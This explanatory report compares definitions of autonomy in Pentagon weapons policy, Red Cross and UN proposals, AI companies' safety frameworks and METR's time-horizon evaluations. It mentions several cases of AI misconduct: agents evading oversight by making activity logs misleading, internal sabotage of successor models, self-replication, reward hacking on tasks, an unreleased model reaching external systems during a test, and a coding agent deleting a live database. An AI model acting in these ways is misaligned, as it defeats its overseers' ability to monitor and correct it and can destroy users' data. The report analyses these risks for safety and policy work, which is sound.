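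It would also partly settle what the drone swarm should do. If the commander meant to attack the tanks only while they were together, the swarm must call off the attack or ask for instructions. With the radio jammed, it can't ask, so it must call off the attack. But the designers would have had to build in a test for whether the tanks were still in formation.

The Department of Defense uses discretion to decide whether a weapon is autonomous, but it also uses scope and supervision to decide whether that autonomy warrants review by three senior officials. The warship's gun can skip the review because it has an operator, defends a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, and fires at objects, not people. It would need the review if the navy adapted it to fire at people or removed the sailor's ability to intervene, even though it selects its own targets with or without these changes.

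An approved weapon also needs a new review if its developers change its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment so substantially that it no longer fits what officials approved. This limit on approval resembles the requirement to state a driving system's level together with its operational design domain.

The definition of an operator-supervised weapon tests supervision better than a count of unsupervised minutes would, because it depends on whether an operator could intervene before the damage became unacceptable. This is close to an *effective check*, a point at which a person or monitor would notice a wrong action and could still stop or undo it. A check after ten seconds might be enough for a gun firing at a missile above an empty sea, but it might be far too late if an airliner were nearby.

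### Human judgment and human control

Weapons of all three classes must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define an appropriate level. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

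The rules don't set a fixed amount of human judgment because the time available for it varies. A crew may have a few seconds to stop an incoming missile but several days to plan an attack on a building. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make a missile-defense gun useless, and a rule loose enough for the gun would be too loose for the attack on the building. But without a fixed amount, nobody can measure compliance. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same weapon leaves enough room for judgment, and nothing in the text would show which of them is right.

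Human judgment also need not continue after launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person has to judge the conditions and choose to use the weapon, which can then act on its own. The rules therefore do not require a "human in the loop", the usual term for someone who makes each targeting decision.

A rival phrase in the international debate is *meaningful human control*. Unlike "judgment", "control" suggests that a person must be able to affect the weapon while it operates. But Just Security finds the two phrases equally ambiguous, and people can also exercise control in advance by restricting where and for how long a weapon may operate and what it may attack.

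### The Red Cross limits and the UN talks

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, asked states to adopt binding restrictions of this kind. Its definition of autonomous weapons is close to the Pentagon's, covering weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, but its proposed rules would limit such weapons directly. The rules would ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people. They would limit how long other autonomous weapons operate, over what area and on what scale. Those weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and could not be used where civilians are present. The rules would also require human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

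The Red Cross gave no figures either, so states would still have to decide how long is too long. Directive 3000.09 leaves the limit to the commander, whose intentions the time and area have to match, whereas under the Red Cross proposal those intentions could themselves be unlawful if they covered too large an area or too long a period. A drone that chose its own human targets for ten seconds in one empty field would be illegal under the proposal, but it might pass the senior review that the directive would require.

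The Red Cross uses discretion to decide which weapons its rules apply to, and then mostly regulates scope and time. A Harpy sent against a radar on an uninhabited island could probably satisfy the Red Cross limits, while one that circled a city for hours probably could not, even though it has the same discretion in both places.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, and since 2017 in a formal group of governmental experts. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban. The US government does not support one, and argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

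As of March 2026, there was no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* aimed for a binding treaty by 2026, but experts at the talks were still discussing draft text in 2025, including how to define the weapons. Just Security cites disagreement over the definition as one reason for the slow progress. A treaty's definition will determine which existing weapons it restricts, so a government that owns many air-defence guns has a reason to prefer one that excludes them.

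### Cyber weapons, mines and targeting software

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. It would therefore not cover an AI agent that chose which enemy computers to break into and wipe, even if the attack shut down a hospital. Other rules might cover the agent, but this directive would not classify it as either autonomous or semi-autonomous.

The rules also exclude mines. A mine can lie in place for years and go off with no operator nearby, so a scale based on unsupervised time would rank it near the top.

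The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which makes targeting software hard to classify. Suppose a program analyzes drone video, selects a tank and sends its position to a missile, which flies there and explodes without anyone approving the target. Neither the missile nor an operator selected the tank. If the "weapon system" includes the program, the combination is autonomous. But if the term covers only the missile, the decision that the directive is supposed to govern was made outside the weapon system.

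CSIS argues that people still read the definition as applying to the munition, although its wording describes what a system does rather than what it is made of. CSIS wants it to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. This follows the directive's own reasoning by extending its test of discretion to software. But CSIS also writes that the directive should reach any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That much broader standard would replace the test of discretion with a test of scope, since a program that schedules ammunition deliveries can lead to a kill without selecting a target.

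### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 a disagreement between Anthropic and the Department of Defense became public. The department wanted to use AI companies' models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow two uses, one of which was fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He describes these weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets", and contrasts them with the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, which he supports.

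Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the warship's gun is autonomous even with a sailor supervising, because it selects and engages targets. For Amodei it might be only partially autonomous, because the sailor is not entirely out of the loop. Two negotiators could therefore agree to rule out "autonomous weapons" but disagree about whether that includes the gun.

The department's public statements did not clarify how it uses the term "autonomous." Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He can hardly have meant everything the directive calls autonomous, since the directive has special provisions for approving supervised defensive weapons.

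OpenAI's agreement with the same department depends even more on wording. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* bars the use of the company's AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever the law or the department's rules require "human control". Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites, requires human judgment, and the Congressional Research Service stresses that this does not mean manual control. The directive alone would trigger the ban in few cases or none if the parties read "control" strictly, but the ban could be much broader if they take the word to include the judgment that the directive requires.

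Without a shared definition, it was hard to tell which weapons Anthropic and the department disagreed about. A definition would not have ended the dispute, though, because Amodei objected that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He offered to work with the department on improving them.

### The ordered update

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also sets a supervision requirement for military AI, "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The memorandum does not define autonomy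 or propose a new test for it.

A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a rushed update would weaken testing and human judgment. He asked six questions, about friendly fire, whether adversaries might exploit accidents to get US forces expelled from allied countries, how the department will balance speed against enemy manipulation, protection for civilians in host countries, whether allies know about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who is responsible for reducing civilian harm. He asked for answers by June 26.

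None of the six questions is about which weapons count as autonomous. Most concern scope, meaning where the weapons will operate and whom they could hurt. The question about friendly fire also covers targeting recommendations from decision-support software, which may not count as a weapon system under the directive. Gallego values the current text partly because it keeps weapons "geographically delimited in use" and allows people to terminate attacks. An update could therefore remove what he most wants to keep without changing the definition.

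The deadline was September 3, 2026. By early December, no reissue of the January 2023 directive was publicly known. The law requires the defense secretary to notify Congress's defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, but the notice might not be public.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets a target of having the new command operating by October 1, 2027. The memo describes the command's mission as leading in "autonomous warfare" by building "unmanned capabilities" quickly and cheaply, but Directive 3000.09 distinguishes autonomous weapons from unmanned ones. Under the directive, an unmanned drone is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot on the ground selects every target.

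## What do AI companies' safety frameworks count as autonomy?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each began with a threshold for autonomy in general and later replaced it with narrower ones, mostly about AI research, cyberattacks or sabotage. The companies write their own frontier safety frameworks, so they can change the definitions quickly. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. The latest appears to be version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

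### Anthropic's early thresholds

Anthropic's original policy had a threshold for *autonomous replication and adaptation*, roughly a model's ability to get money and computers, copy itself onto the computers and keep going without help. A model that reached the threshold would automatically have needed the stricter safeguards of ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. A model surviving this way would need a lot of discretion, since nobody would tell it how to earn money, and it would have wide scope and a long time unsupervised. But Anthropic tested only whether a model had the skills. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the benchmark for its first year of autonomy tests as tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

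In October 2024 Anthropic turned its autonomy threshold into a checkpoint, which would prompt more tests and faster preparation but no automatic upgrade in safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not need ASL-3. The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, which was split in two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it had "the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work". It would cross the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling combines growth in computing power with better algorithms.

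The 2023 threshold described a model that could keep itself running without its owners, while AI R&D-4 described one that could do a junior researcher's job. Junior researchers usually receive a project and work out how to carry it out, so automating the job takes a fair amount of discretion. It does not take much scope or unsupervised time, because a model could qualify while working on one isolated computer with a supervisor reading every line it wrote. Anthropic still connected this threshold with loss of control, and wrote in 2025 that the main danger at that level was "autonomous internal sabotage" by AI systems, not theft of the model.

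By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether its models had crossed AI R&D-4. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the model's use, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

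### The threshold for misaligned systems

Version 3.4 has a separate threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", meaning systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend. It covers systems that are "highly relied on" and have both "extensive access to sensitive assets" and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

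Whether a model is highly relied on depends on how people use it. If a company has one copy of a model review every change to its software and leaves a second copy unused, only the first is highly relied on. Reliance mostly concerns scope, because more depends on that copy's work, but it can also increase unsupervised time if people come to trust the work and stop checking it.

Access to sensitive assets is another form of scope, based on what a system has permission to use. Anthropic does not specify whether it means the access a system is supposed to have or the access it actually has. The two were very different at PocketOS, the car rental software company whose coding agent deleted a live database.

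The capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation is a capability that mainly concerns discretion. Requiring only a moderate level of it is sensible, because a system that can already reach the files used to train the next model does not need to be a brilliant researcher to damage them.

Subterfuge is also a capability, but it affects unsupervised time. If an engineer reads an agent's activity log every hour, a harmful action goes unnoticed for at most an hour when the log is accurate, but could go unnoticed for months if the agent can make the log misleading. Anthropic makes a similar connection in its recommended safeguards, where it notes that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage, which is close to requiring an effective check.

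Since the threshold combines all of these, whether a model meets it can depend on where the model is used. A moderately capable coding agent working in a student's sealed test folder does not meet it. The same agent might meet it if an AI company let it filter the training data for the company's next model and write up that model's safety tests. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where systems could "manipulate how their successor systems are trained and deployed".

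Anthropic's policy doesn't define "highly", "extensive" or "moderate" precisely enough for anyone to measure them. It also leaves open whether very wide access could make up for slightly less than moderate skill. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about the same agent, particularly since they must also judge how it might affect a catastrophe years later.

Anthropic recommends that any company whose systems cross this threshold make "a strong argument" that the systems will not carry out such sabotage. It expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it. The argument could rest on restricting access, reviewing code, monitoring the systems, or showing that they lack the ability or the tendency to deceive people.

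### Replacing the researchers or doubling the pace

Anthropic's other threshold for loss of control concerns automated research. It can be met in either of two ways, which this report calls the staff-replacement test and the pace test.

Models meet the staff-replacement test if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $500 million a year, models that could replace them for $2.5 billion would count. The test requires far more discretion than AI R&D-4 did, because somebody on a research staff has to decide which questions are worth pursuing. But it is still a test of capability, so models could meet it even if people at Anthropic chose every project.

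For the pace test to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

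Gains in AI multiply, so doubling the rate of progress means squaring a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 9×. A company progressing at double the rate would make two normal years of progress in one, an improvement of 9 × 9, or 81×. An improvement of 18×, though twice as large as 9×, would equal only about 1.3 normal years of progress.

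This is also why doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Suppose AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, and computing power still grows by 3× a year. If algorithmic progress doubled, algorithms would improve by 9× and the combined gain would be 27×, one and a half times the normal rate. To reach 81×, double the normal rate, algorithms would have to improve by 27×, or three normal years' worth. Researchers' productivity might have to more than triple to achieve that, since researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for the same computers.

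Anthropic has had to clarify the pace test twice. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic ruled out that reading in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools dramatically speed up progress but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall rate constant. Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

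The pace test can give a different result from every measure of autonomy. Suppose one company gives a thousand researchers AI assistants, has a person approve every experiment, and doubles its rate of progress. A rival hands all its research to agents that nobody watches, and its rate of progress stays the same. Only the first company meets the pace test. The rival might meet the staff-replacement test if its agents are good and cheap enough, but the lack of supervision would not be the reason.

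Elsewhere in its policy, Anthropic does treat autonomy in practice as a trigger. Its periodic risk reports must cover certain models that it uses only internally, including at least any that it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This requirement depends on how a model is used, which an observer could check directly. But Anthropic does not define "fully autonomous", so it is unclear whether research still qualifies if a person glances at the results once a week.

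### OpenAI's split

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had a category called *model autonomy*, graded from Low to Critical. A model counted as Critical if it could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal instruction, copy itself out past the company's security, or do AI research fully autonomously. A model might have one of these abilities without the others, such as being very good at AI research but bad at earning money to rent a server. OpenAI would need different safeguards for a model that could escape than for one that could speed up research.

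In April 2025 OpenAI split up its model autonomy category. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories", covering biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, OpenAI considers a capability relevant only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Autonomous replication and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction from a person, became "Research Categories", which are for risks that OpenAI does not understand well enough or cannot yet evaluate properly. The categories closest to the old model autonomy category therefore no longer have thresholds.

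In OpenAI's self-improvement category, a model reaches High if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Such an assistant could work under constant supervision. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it helps produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024.

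OpenAI's Critical threshold also includes a pace test, but a much stricter one than Anthropic's. OpenAI's test is met when progress is five times as fast as in 2024, and Anthropic's when progress is twice as fast as Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly. If the baselines were the same, a company that tripled its rate of progress would meet Anthropic's test but not OpenAI's.

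The cybersecurity category keeps more of the ordinary meaning of autonomy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold. "With the right tools and access", Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. This describes both discretion and scope, but as capabilities, so Astra would still meet the threshold if OpenAI disconnected it from the internet.

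The April 2025 text appears to be the latest published version of OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI linked to the announcement of that version when it classified Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was preparing another version. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also tightening its models' network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal test. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

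OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes an interim practice that organises safeguards by stage. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them to the public. The stages differ in scope, since each connects a model to more systems and people, whereas the published thresholds are based on capability.

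The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the April 2025 version for covering misalignment during internal use, but calls its approach to safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also objects that the framework commits OpenAI to little, because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that safeguards work. This is a fair complaint, and better definitions of autonomy would not answer it, because a company could classify a model perfectly and still accept weak evidence that its monitoring works.

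### Google DeepMind's split

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, had an autonomy threshold for models that could acquire resources by themselves and use them to run additional copies on rented hardware. The threshold closely resembled Anthropic's original replication threshold and also combined discretion, scope and unsupervised time in one capability.

The company dropped that threshold in its February 2025 version but kept two separate thresholds for AI research. One covers models that substantially accelerate AI progress beyond historical rates. The other covers models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. This automation threshold is narrower than Anthropic's staff-replacement test, because a model only has to replace one team at a time, and it is stricter on cost.

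The 2025 framework also added levels for *instrumental reasoning*, which means working out how to achieve a goal, including by deceiving people. A model reaches the lower level if it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. This is similar to "subterfuge" in Anthropic's policy. Both concern whether supervision would work against a model that tried to avoid it, which the time between checks cannot measure.

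The September 2025 version kept the two research thresholds and treated instrumental reasoning as part of an exploratory approach to misalignment. It also defined the acceleration threshold by what a model has been used to do, so no one can confirm that a model has met it until the acceleration has begun.

### How the thresholds compare

The table sorts the thresholds by what an assessor would have to examine. "None directly" means that a model could cross the threshold with little discretion, scope or unsupervised time.

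| Threshold | Capability, permission or practice? | Discretion, scope or time? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 2023:** replication and adaptation | Capability | All three |
| **Anthropic, 2025:** automating entry-level research | Capability | Discretion |
| **Anthropic, 2025:** accelerating effective scaling | Capability | None directly |
| **Anthropic, 3.4:** "highly relied on" | Practice | Scope, sometimes time |
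| **Anthropic, 3.4:** "extensive access to sensitive assets" | Permission | Scope |
| **Anthropic, 3.4:** "autonomous, goal-directed operation" | Capability | Discretion |
| **Anthropic, 3.4:** "subterfuge" | Capability | Time |
| **Anthropic, 3.4:** replacing all research staff | Capability | Discretion |
| **Anthropic, 3.4:** doubling the rate of progress | Practice, or a forecast of it | None directly |
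| **OpenAI, 2023:** Critical model autonomy | Capability | All three for replication, discretion for research |
| **OpenAI, 2025:** Critical cybersecurity | Capability | Discretion and scope |
| **OpenAI, 2025:** High self-improvement | Capability, judged by its effect | None directly |
| **OpenAI, 2025:** Critical self-improvement (superhuman researcher) | Capability | Discretion |
| **OpenAI, 2025:** Critical self-improvement (five times the pace) | Practice | None directly |
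| **Google DeepMind, 2024:** acquiring resources and running copies | Capability | All three |
| **Google DeepMind, 2025:** automating any research team | Capability | Discretion |
| **Google DeepMind, 2025:** accelerating AI progress | Practice | None directly |
| **Google DeepMind, 2025:** instrumental reasoning | Capability | Time |

Permission appears only in one phrase of Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems. None of the thresholds limits how long an agent may run before someone checks it, or lists the systems it may access. Companies instead set such limits as safeguards that follow from a classification.

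### The case for measuring capability

The main argument for capability thresholds is that a company can test whether a model reaches them before release. It can find out, for example, whether the model can break into a well-defended network, and prepare safeguards in time. At that stage it does not know which databases a customer will connect the model to, or whether the customer will read the model's requests before approving them.

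Capabilities also stay with a model when its permissions change. An administrator can quickly give an agent new access. A thief who copies the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, can connect it to anything and remove every limit on its running time. These changes matter little if the model cannot do serious damage even with good tools. Anthropic accepts this kind of argument for misaligned systems, allowing a safety case to "rely heavily on capability limitations" when the risk is first becoming plausible.

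The objection to capability thresholds is that the same test result can describe very different risks. Suppose a model can find and exploit security flaws in one attempt out of ten. A successful attempt would harm nobody in a sealed laboratory with copies of old software, but it could shut down a hospital's wards if the model were connected to the hospital's network. The model's rating against the threshold would be the same in both places, so the company would need other information to identify the danger.

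It can also miss harm that takes little skill, such as the deletion at PocketOS. Frontier safety frameworks rightly wouldn't treat deleting a database as a catastrophic capability, because they are about much larger disasters. But wide access can make a modest ability dangerous even at that scale, which is presumably why Anthropic requires only "moderate" capacity from systems with extensive access.

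A company also can't test capability without assuming some connections. It has to choose a scaffold, and a model with a browser and a code runner may pass a test that it fails without them. OpenAI acknowledges this with the phrase "with the right tools and access". Astra's grade therefore applies to a model together with a set of tools, even though OpenAI assigns it to the model.

The advantage of testing early is also smaller than it looks, because AI companies use their own models before they sell them. Anthropic expects misaligned systems to first become dangerous during this internal use. The model that led OpenAI to tighten its permissions had not been released, so a test before public release would have come too late. A company would have to test a model before its own staff connected it to anything important.

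Capability thresholds are still worth having, since a company can use them to decide when to prepare, even before it knows how people will use a model. They are a poor basis for deciding that a particular agent is safe, because its safety also depends on what it can reach and who would notice a mistake. Of the three companies' thresholds, Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems accounts for these factors best, although it is the vaguest.

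### Anthropic's November 2026 determination

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement through three versions of the filing for the company's planned share sale. In the original, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred. On November 10 it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and its expectations for future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

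The day before that last filing, Anthropic published safety documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain, and Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers. The two documents are compatible because Anthropic had met the pace test, which depends on the trend across its models, but still seemed well short of the staff-replacement test. A reader who heard only that Anthropic had crossed its "automated R&D" threshold could easily think that its models were ready to replace its researchers.

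#### METR's estimate

The best public evidence on the pace test comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

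That conclusion relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

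METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate is 1.9 times the old one and the causes add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. This would fit Anthropic's condition that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, although METR stressed how uncertain the 80% was. Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

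METR could share its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

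People who agree on most of the data still disagree about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the risk report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, read METR's later assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by November (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

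The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the exact date deserves little weight. Anthropic's decision to count expected acceleration helps because benchmark scores reveal a speedup only after the faster research has produced a model. A company that waited for a clear result could be a model generation late.

#### What the pace says about autonomy

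METR's public estimate shows little about how autonomous Anthropic's agents are. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate could come from agents that choose their own experiments and run them overnight, or from agents that write code while researchers make every decision. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic distinguishes the acceleration it already saw from an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", a stage it had not reached.

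Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Extrapolations like this are fragile, but if this one is roughly right, Anthropic met its pace test more than six months before its AI systems would take over most of the decisions about what to research.

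The pace still matters for supervision. Suppose a team can carefully review 100 experiments a week, and AI tools raise the number run to 200. Unless the team grows or reviews faster, half the experiments will go ahead without careful review, even if the agents' instructions and access stay the same. Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its work in a way that people might find hard to understand and control.

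Anthropic's planned response to the threshold mostly addresses that problem. The company intends to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. It calls this an "eyes on everything" state. This monitoring could help someone notice sabotage sooner, if the AI systems reading the logs are reliable. Anthropic also plans more security research and systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers models past the threshold.

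Outsiders cannot yet check the forecast behind the determination. METR could not discuss forecasts for future models, and according to Zinner, Anthropic's filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

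## What do agent evaluations measure when they report hours?

The best-known evaluation of AI agents, by METR, reports a *time horizon* in hours. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that METR predicts an agent will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It is easy to mistake for a measure of unsupervised time. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

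### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR begins with a suite of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks that take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours. Most are software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each has instructions and an automatic scoring method.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and timing them. Each task typically gets about four attempts (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR has no usable times for 29%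 of the tasks, so it relies on an expert's estimate for those.

METR next connects the model to a scaffold and runs the resulting agent on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives six independent runs per task, though another METR note gives eight as typical. Nobody helps the agent during a run, and each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model may process. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then look for *reward hacking*, where an agent passes without properly doing the task, and correct the affected scores.

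Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. Using the logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. The curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs for the task and p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success. METR chooses the values of h and k that best fit the agent's results. The number k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half.

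If h = 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) and k = 1, the agent's predicted success rate is 91% on a half-hour task and about 33% on a ten-hour task. An 80% chance of success requires t/h = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is 289/4, or about 72 minutes.

Two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability. If k were 2, the 80% horizon would be about 145 minutes. Real curves can be much flatter than either of these. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at just under 12 hours, but its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a k of roughly 0.6. For someone who needs a job done properly four times out of five, Opus 4.6 is therefore suited to tasks of about an hour.

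The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, even when the average is 50%. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. A user would learn more from knowing which of these groups a task falls into than from knowing the horizon.

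### Human hours and running hours

METR says that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can act autonomously. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that worked four times as fast as a person would take one hour to finish a task that takes a person four. Its running time would not affect its horizon, which is calculated only from the human times and the agent's passes and fails.

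An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. An agent that solved them one after another, taking 15 minutes over each, would run for more than ten days without facing a task longer than an hour. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

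A rule for agents with horizons above eight hours could miss an agent that does maths problems for ten days, but apply to a much more capable agent that a user stops and checks every five minutes.

### How precise are the estimates?

The estimate for Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, listed the width of this interval among the method's limits and wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Later that month, Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the top of the interval from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. Intervals soon widened again as the models improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

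METR did not have enough long tasks. None of its 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite.

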